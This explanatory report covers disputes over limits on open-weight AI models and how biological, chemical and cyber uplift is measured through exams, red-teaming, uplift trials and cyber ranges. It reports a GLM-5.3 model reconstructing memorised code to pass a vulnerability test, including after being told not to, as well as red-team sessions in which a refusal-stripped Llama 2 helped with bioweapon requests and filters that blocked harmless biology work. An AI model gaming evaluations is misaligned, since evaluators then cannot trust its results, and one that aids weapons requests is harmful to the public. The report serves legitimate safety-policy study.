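When Anthropic refused to sign the letter, some people accused it of wanting a ban. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that it agreed with much of the letter, including the points about access, competition and customers' control.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will not reliably do what people intend. Here he thinks open weights may carry more risk, because developers lose control of them after release. But he does not think stopping American businesses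 from using Chinese models would help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on large quantities of another model's output. He would require "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

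Only the testing proposal directly concerns a weapons limit. Amodei writes that testing should show whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can mitigate it, and he does not assume that the models would fail. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open weights safer. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

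Amodei does not say in the post how much dangerous ability is too much. He calls open-weight models a public good only if they "don't have dangerous capabilities", which on a strict reading would exclude a model that could help an attacker even slightly. He also does not explain in the post what should happen to a model that fails the tests. He had been clearer in a June essay, which he published with a legislative proposal on testing. Coin Insider quotes him as writing that the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". An open-weight release cannot be reversed, so a regulator would have to judge the model correctly before it was released.

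Amodei disagrees with the letter, rejecting the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. His wording makes the letter sound more certain than it is. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they did not use the word "necessarily". They did write without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, but that could be true even if attackers gained more.

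### Why biology might favour the attacker

To support his second disagreement, Amodei argues that biology may have a strong "attacker-defender asymmetry". The argument has three steps:

1. A sufficiently capable model may let an attacker turn a virus that could cause a pandemic into a weapon quickly, using materials that are widely available.
2. Defending a population against such a weapon takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.
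3. Giving the same model to attackers and defenders would therefore help the attackers first, and many people could die before the defenders caught up.

This directly challenges Zuckerberg's idea of a balance of power. His August essay argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, everyone could find and fix the weaknesses, making systems safer than they are now. The example works because a model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it, and people can install the repair within days. But if a model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

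Zuckerberg's own proposals partly accept this difference. If wide access to AI were enough to protect people from biological attacks, governments would have less need to control physical materials or approve treatments faster. He and Amodei disagree more about how likely such attacks are. Zuckerberg points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. That is somewhat reassuring, but attacks may also have been rare because they were difficult, and a capable model could make them easier.

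Amodei's first step is also a prediction about future models, and it depends partly on how easily people can get the materials. In June 2026 he joined Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI in calling for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. They called their letter a "rare moment of agreement", according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026). If screening worked well, an attacker might still be unable to get the materials a model recommended, and the asymmetry would be smaller.

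Executives of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists Sayash Kapoor, who with colleagues set out the marginal-risk approach to open models, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig among the signatories. People who disagree about publishing models can support mandatory screening because it restricts materials and not model weights. For the same reason, their signatures are not evidence that they would accept a limit on weights.

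Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Tests can measure how much further people get with a model than without one, but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which also affects the answer. Someone would have to estimate that speed separately, so two governments with the same test results could reach different conclusions.

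### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's public statements that July were more favorable to open weights than Anthropic's, but less specific. Two days before the letter, a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework that should let the United States evaluate new models quickly, manage the risks and get the strongest tools to cyber defenders. The spokesperson also said advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work.

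On 23 July, journalists asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about the proposed ban. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he repeated that the company believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", without directly opposing a ban. OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories the next day. According to The State of AI, Altman said he was glad to see support for open weights, and the company signed over the weekend.

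None of these statements includes a weapons limit, but OpenAI already had one for its own models in its Preparedness Framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI wants the same limit for everyone. A national framework that can "manage risks" might include the power to stop a release, or might only help the government prepare for one.

### Where the speakers stand

The table sorts the main speakers by what they have said about limits, not by whether they support open weights in general.

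| Position | Who | What they have said |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a limit | Anthropic | Regulators should be able to block models that fail safety tests |
| | OpenAI | Its own models need safeguards at "High", whether open or closed |
| | Meta, in its framework | Models at "high" need tested safeguards before deployment |
| | Z.ai, in the framework it helped to write | Developers should suspend the release of a model in the red zone |
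| Accept testing or review, but name no fixed weapons limit | Zuckerberg, in August 2026 | Government should see models early, and Meta's directors should approve release criteria |
| | Nvidia | Openness needs safeguards and rigorous evaluation |
| | Hassabis, in his July 2026 proposal | A standards body should test the most capable models |
| Reject a government approval process | David Sacks | An agency would cause queues and weaken the United States against China |
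| State no weapons limit in the joint statements they signed | Hugging Face, Mistral, EleutherAI, Reflection | Restrictions should not be premature or apply to all open models |

Meta and its chief executive, Zuckerberg, are in different rows because the company's framework is more specific than his essay. Moonshot has also applied a relative limit to its own models, and both Moonshot and Z.ai made further statements as their models improved.

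None of these speakers defends publishing a model known to give serious help with a biological weapon. Even Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, can object to a regulator holding up releases without believing that developers should publish whatever they build. The speakers may share a minimum limit, but it covers only models that everyone already agrees are dangerous, and developers are unlikely to face many of those cases.

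### Whether testing is close to a consensus

Amodei wrote that testing models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release was "close to a consensus". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, as saying two weeks earlier that "everyone at the frontier" agreed third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards.

The heads of three of the largest closed developers, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, have each published a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable models. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* says the process could apply to such models from any country, open or closed, while less capable models from start-ups or academia would be exempt. Amodei asked for something very similar two weeks later. Hassabis also warned in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls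 for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open models could contain grave biological and nuclear threats that no government could control.

The three men agreed less about what a test should lead to. Amodei wanted a federal agency that would have the power from the start to block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, which would begin with voluntary reviews and might later make them compulsory. Altman proposed an international forum that would certify countries and companies, and enforce compliance by controlling access to advanced models and markets. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that by 15 August Amodei also supported a body like the one Hassabis had described.

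Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a less strict version.

Outside this group the agreement is weaker. Zuckerberg, whose essay came out after Clark spoke, would give the government copies of models still in training, so that officials could examine them and use them to strengthen important computer systems. But he opposes a fixed review process for every release, and warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones move ahead. He allows that more time might sometimes lead to safer solutions if American developers led by more than a few months. Under his plan the government would learn about a danger early but would not necessarily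 be able to stop the release.

The July letter's signatories support "benchmarking and evaluation" but do not ask for it to be compulsory or to happen before release. The Trump administration was preparing a process for companies to submit their most advanced models for review, but Forlini reports that it would technically be voluntary. Sacks opposed any approval agency.

Amodei's claim is therefore about right for outside testing in general, at least among the leading American developers, but too strong for mandatory testing. Even if all developers agreed on mandatory tests, they would not have agreed on a limit. They could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they judge the result against different baselines.

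### The charge of protecting closed companies

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily follow but start-ups and open-model developers cannot. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Sacks's summary of the dispute, that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

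Amodei answered part of this charge in a post on X on 15 August. He said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain amount, or apply only to the most advanced models. He wrote that the right rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

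These exemptions would protect most start-ups, but the ones that answer Sacks best would leave the largest gaps in a weapons limit. If a rule exempted every company with less than $100 million in annual revenue, it would not apply to a small company that published a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon. An exemption based on training costs has a similar weakness, because a company could cheaply adapt a powerful model that someone else had published. A rule that applies to any model above a certain level of ability would avoid both problems, but a small company whose model reached that level would have to follow the same rule as Anthropic.

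The same rule can also burden an open-weight developer more, since a closed model that fails a test may still go on sale with extra safeguards. An open-weight developer that had to keep its weights private could still sell access, as Moonshot does, but its product would lose much of its appeal. Sacks is right that a neutral rule could help closed companies, but that doesn't show that they invented the danger, or that the rule would be wrong if the danger were real.

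Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, so regulation and competition can coexist. The comparison is only partly convincing, since very few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. But this also weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can probably afford to have it tested. A long delay or a refusal would hurt the developer much more than the cost of the test.

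Some supporters of open models have commercial motives too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models, benefit from cheaper ones. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that the only reason to ban open models approaching the frontier may be to protect closed companies from competition. They also want the United States and China to cooperate on safety guidelines and evaluations, partly to keep people outside either government from misusing advanced AI. They object to banning capable open models as a class, but that objection would not necessarily apply to a limit that stopped only those that failed a weapons test.

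## How biological and chemical uplift is measured, and why the results are disputed

Nobody can directly test whether a model crosses a weapons limit, because that would mean letting people try to make a weapon. Researchers instead use substitutes, from written exams for models to trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. The more realistic substitutes take longer and cost more, so developers run them less often and usually with few people.

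### Knowledge tests

Knowledge tests measure what a model knows or can work out on paper. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote one whose questions combine text with images. In the hardest version, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts average 22.1%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% in the model's system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Opus 4.5 also beat the human baseline on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge from another collection.

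Developers can easily repeat these tests on every new model. Anthropic ran its own tests on several versions of Opus 4.5, including some without refusal training, and reported the highest score. But a test without human participants can't show how much a model would help anyone. Experts write many of the questions in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

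Anthropic uses most of its tests for what it calls "rule-out". A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. As models have passed more of these tests, Anthropic has had to depend more on evidence from people, which is slower to collect.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful that help would be. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity red-teamed Opus 4.5 over two days and found that it made fewer critical errors than earlier models and had some credible ideas. Anthropic treated this as an early warning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model for two or three days within a one-week window.

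Experts who red-team a model can follow up a surprising answer and may find dangers that no exam question covers. But red-teaming usually has no comparison group, and another expert might ask different questions and reach a different conclusion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming can show that a dangerous ability exists, but not whether a model systematically helps people who lack expertise. An expert can also discard mistakes by the model that a novice might follow.

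### Trials with written plans

In an uplift trial, researchers usually assign people at random to two groups, give both groups internet access and give one group a model as well. Everyone does the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. In a written-plan trial, participants describe how they would carry out a project but don't do it.

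*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon held that year in which 17 people asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for help with a biological weapon, while making their pretended intentions obvious. The original version usually refused, while one that other developers had modified to remove its refusals nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close.

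Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however good the models' safeguards were. They extrapolated this from a study showing that a model without refusals was more forthcoming. Every participant could use both models and search the web, so there was no search-only group to show how much participants would have found without the model that didn't refuse.

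A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, did include an internet-only group. According to Gupta and colleagues, it compared 15 teams and found no statistically significant difference in workability between plans made with AI models and plans made with the internet alone. The models dated from summer 2023, and with so few teams the study could probably have detected only a very large effect.

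Such trials were still rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Each group in Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people and up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. It had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. For biology and chemistry, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. They were divided into three groups:

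- One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.
- Another planned only without the model.
- The last had the model from the start.

This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues called an effect "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

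Only the radiological results met this standard. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological risk before wider deployment, and when it retested the model, it found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Biology showed the least concerning uplift of the four fields, although experts still rated the model's instructions as expert level in 19% of the biological plans made with it.

"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". One of the scales was the estimated chance, from 0% to 100%, that a stage of the plan would succeed. A rise from 1% to 9% would not have counted as material uplift because it is less than 10 points, even though it would make success nine times as likely. The rule would also not have counted a model that greatly helped people improve existing plans but not write new ones, although an attacker might need only the first kind of help.

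Some trials use questions with definite answers instead of plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet.

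### A result of 1.97 against a limit of 2

Anthropic has also run trials with experts to help judge whether its models have reached its higher limit. PhD-level participants wrote a detailed plan for a difficult virology project, and Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that either of two results would be an important sign of greater ability: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per plan, out of a possible 18.

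| Model | Average score with the model | Compared with the internet-only group | Critical failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |
| Sign of greater ability | | More than 2 times | Fewer than 4.5 |

Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives an average of about 0.339 for the internet-only group. The group with Opus 4.5 would have reached the limit of 2 with an average of 0.678, which is 0.01 higher than its actual average. In a group of ten, one plan scoring 0.1 more would have been enough, and two careful graders could easily differ by that much.

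The gap between 1.97 and 2 could also be due to chance. Anthropic's text gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval. Suppose, as an invented example, that each group had ten people and individual scores typically varied by 0.15 around the average. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would then run from about 1.4 to 2.7, or from about 1.8 to 2.2 with 100 people in each group. With the same variation, Anthropic would need more than 4,000 experts in each group to tell 1.97 from 2 with confidence.

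The time limit also affects scores. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, so Anthropic compared each model with its own internet-only group. This was fair, but it makes the uplift limit depend on how well people do without a model. The highest possible score is 1, so if a future internet-only group averaged more than 0.5, no group using a model could double that score.

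The number of critical failures was further from the limit, and Anthropic expected even one failure to make a plan unworkable. A score 1.97 times as high therefore does not mean that people were 1.97 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached the higher threshold but said the case was less clear than it would like. That conclusion seems reasonable, although a ratio of 2.03 would have been nearly the same evidence.

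### Novices in a laboratory

The closest substitute for real weapons work is a trial in which people do harmless laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The organisers gave everyone safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

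The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models making novices much less successful, making no difference, or more than doubling their success rate.

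The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. They later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including one core task that 68.8% of them completed, compared with 55.3% of the others. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers then pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

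The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the stages as separate tasks. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

### Results from 2026

The newest evidence on closed models comes mostly from Anthropic's system cards. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures in an expert trial. That is below the 4.5 that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, but the company still judged that the model had not crossed its higher limit. The same notes give 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, worse than the 5.8 for the older Opus 4.5. The participants, task or grading may have changed between the trials, so these numbers may not show a real trend.

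By June, Anthropic called its judgement on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but still placed it below the higher limit. In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

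An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement, perhaps from fewer than ten experts. In one automated test, people had two or three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (small pieces of text), which costs about $50. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They also criticise Anthropic for not reporting any independent check of its biological and chemical results.

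In 2025 the higher limit concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, but by September 2026 it concerned replacing rare experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Rewording the limit may make it more useful, but it also makes verdicts on different models harder to compare.

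Anthropic now sells its strongest model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### How little is known about chemical weapons

The companies' limits usually mention chemical and biological weapons together, but most of the evidence is about biology. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, relying on partners for assessments and monitoring customers' use. Two experts tested Mythos Preview on chemical weapons, according to *Section 2*, and only three experts gave feedback on Mythos 5.1. The Active Site trial did not cover chemistry.

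The Amazon trial, with 137 people in its chemical groups, is the most substantial separate evidence. It found no material uplift, but experts rated the model's instructions as expert level in 69% of the chemical plans made with it, the highest share in any of the four fields. The model also improved the practical side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, by almost enough to count as material, though it did not improve their science.

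Biological results are a poor guide to chemical ones because the materials, skills and ways of causing harm differ. The Amazon trial suggests this too, since the same model had different effects in each of its four fields. A developer that sets one limit for both kinds of weapon therefore knows much less about whether its model has crossed the chemical part of that limit than the biological part.

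### Whether information is the bottleneck

Openness advocates often argue that tests exaggerate the danger. They say that textbooks and papers already contain most of the information needed to make a weapon, and that what stops people is the need for equipment, materials and practical skill. The Active Site trial supports this. Models that did very well on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

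In one of the two novice trials, Zhang and colleagues found that models made people about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In the other, done in a laboratory, the best estimate of uplift was about 1.4 times. The trials used different tasks and measures, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, and the larger one may not apply to laboratory work.

Restriction advocates reply that tests understate the danger because participants get less help from the models than they could. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices failed to get help that was available. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a mistake. But Hong and colleagues also found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at the one task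 examined, so using the models more might not have helped.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors in biology and may connect to automated laboratory equipment. A novice's lack of skill matters less if a machine does the practical work.

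A model might also help trained scientists. They already have much of the practical skill that the novice participants lacked, so information might be a more important obstacle for them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. This does not show how much Claude helped them, but a trial with novices would not have measured that help.

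Anthropic reports that the experts it consulted generally considered practical skill important, though some thought people overstated it as a barrier. The bottleneck argument is therefore fairly strong for novices using the models of 2025, and weaker for skilled people and newer models. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more participants would test this argument directly. If the models did much better on written tests but novices were no more successful in the laboratory, openness advocates would have a much stronger case.

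### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Developers have to choose safeguards before this dispute is settled, so several added them in 2025 without proof that a model had crossed their limit. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards it had planned for models that could give such help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, published that July, describes treating a new product as "High" in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. OpenAI applied the same standard to cyberattacks in August 2026.

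This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and who bears that burden can decide whether a model is released. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that doubles a novice's chance of success. The Active Site trial found no significant evidence of a doubling, but its confidence interval reached 2.62, so it did not rule one out. Given that result, a developer could release the model if advocates of restriction had to prove danger, but not if the developer had to prove safety.

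The burden of proof also affects the size of trial a developer would want to run. If critics must prove that a model is dangerous, a small trial suits the developer because it will probably not detect any uplift. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe gives it a reason to pay for a large trial. This is a good argument for the "cannot rule out" standard, at least while developers organise most of the tests.

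An openness advocate could fairly object that nobody can rule out a danger completely. Once models pass all the easy tests, the standard may cover every capable model, whether or not it would help an attacker. Caution also hinders honest users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones. The filters still blocked work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

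The "cannot rule out" standard restricts open-weight developers more, because they cannot release a doubtful model behind filters and loosen the filters later. However, the mistakes the standard prevents are also harder to undo when the weights are open. One compromise would be to set in advance how large an effect a trial must exclude, and with what confidence. Developers would then know what evidence would be enough, and critics could not keep asking for more.

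Closed developers do not always hold themselves to the full burden of showing that a model is below a limit. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the lower limit, but in 2026 it placed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below the higher limit while admitting that it was uncertain. Both decisions may have been right, but a strict "cannot rule out" standard would treat substantial doubt as a reason to act as if the model had crossed the limit.

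### Why there is no common number

Even if developers agreed on who has to prove what, their results would be hard to compare. In Anthropic's expert trial, the average score rose from about 0.34 to 0.67. That rise, about a third of the scale, is more than three times the minimum Amazon requires for a material effect, but it falls just short of Anthropic's own limit of a doubling. A rise from 1% to 9% would exceed Anthropic's limit but fall below Amazon's minimum. The trials involved different people and tasks, but the two rules would still give conflicting results for scores like these if both companies ran the same trial.

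*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) converts companies' limits into expected harm, which is the number of attempts each year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that a success causes. The harm a model adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. The paper then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, so a model with open weights can count for more than one offered to the public as a service.

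Uplift trials measure, at most, how much a model changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people a year attempt an attack, 1% of them succeed, and each success harms 1,000 people, for an expected harm of 200 people a year. A model that doubles the success rate to 2% raises this to 400. If the model also encourages another 20 people to try, the total reaches 800. A perfect uplift trial would capture the doubling but miss two-thirds of the added harm, because it cannot measure how many more people would try. If nobody were trying, the same uplift would add no harm unless the model led someone to start.

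Anterola and colleagues find the biological evidence too thin to support a number. Biological attacks are rare, so little is known about how many people try or how often they succeed, and nobody knows how well scores on a written test predict success in a laboratory. Anterola and colleagues want a shared way of measuring risk and a shared minimum standard, and in biology the measurement may have to come first. If developers used the same tasks, the same internet-only comparison and the same grading, outsiders could at least tell which of two models gave more help, even if they disagreed about how much help is too much.

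## How cyber uplift is measured, and what defenders gain

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its help with biological weapons. A model can attack real software on a sealed computer without endangering anyone, so testers don't need a harmless substitute for the real task. But a limit on hacking is harder to agree on, because defenders need nearly the same ability as attackers.

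### Why cyber is the hardest part of the limit

An attacker looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do things its makers never intended, and then writes an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. A software company looks for the same flaws to repair them, and may also write exploits to find out which are serious. A model must therefore be able to find flaws an attacker could use if it is to help a company check its own code. Some biological research also has both peaceful and dangerous uses, but a hospital can treat its patients without a model that can explain how to make a weapon.

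Hacking ability also tends to improve along with ordinary programming ability. A model that can follow a large program and correct its mistakes has much of the skill needed to notice mistakes an attacker could use. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, although "emergent" suggests that these capabilities were a by-product of learning to code.

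A model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that its training data may be the reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. This explanation is uncertain, and Lawfare reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that copying can explain Kimi K3's performance. If hacking ability depends partly on the training data, a developer could leave some of that data out, as Moonshot later did, but the model would then also be less useful to defenders.

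### What the tests measure

The simplest tests consist of single tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a set of 70, from ones suited to a technical person with little security experience to ones that usually require a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Exploit benchmarks give a model known software flaws and measure how far it gets towards full control of the software. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

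These tests all measure what a model can do by itself, so none of them is an uplift trial. They fit OpenAI's cyber limit, which doesn't depend on who is helped, but they don't show how much faster an experienced criminal would work with the model.

A model that succeeds on one of these tests could also still be unable to cause real damage. An exploit benchmark gives the model the flaw, which a real attacker would usually have to find. The range starts the model inside the network and contains a route to the target that the designers put there. The range has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real attacker would also have to choose a worthwhile victim and find a way to profit from the break-in.

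Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on known vulnerabilities. The paper that introduced CyberGym also describes a search for unknown ones. The search produced 759 crashes, and people who checked them by hand found nine new vulnerabilities, according to noze. That is about one for every 84 crashes, so people still have a lot of sorting to do after the model finishes.

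Remembering code from training can also raise a model's score. The security research firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code after Irregular told it not to. A model that depends on memory will probably do worse on a company's private software, which won't be in its training data.

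Scores may also understate the danger. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models and thinks its results for them are slightly too low. A skilled attacker could train a downloaded model further, or take over at the step where it gets stuck.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but far behind the leading American models.

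| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an exploit benchmark | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The choice of baseline matters as much in cyber as it does in biology. On the exploit benchmark, Kimi K3 scored about eight percentage points above the best downloadable model but 44 points below the best closed models, so it added nothing over the closed models. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. UK AISI / CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so its scores, though lower, were closer than the closed models' scores to what a member of the public could get.

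Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed six or seven. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a few failures would probably alert the defenders. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

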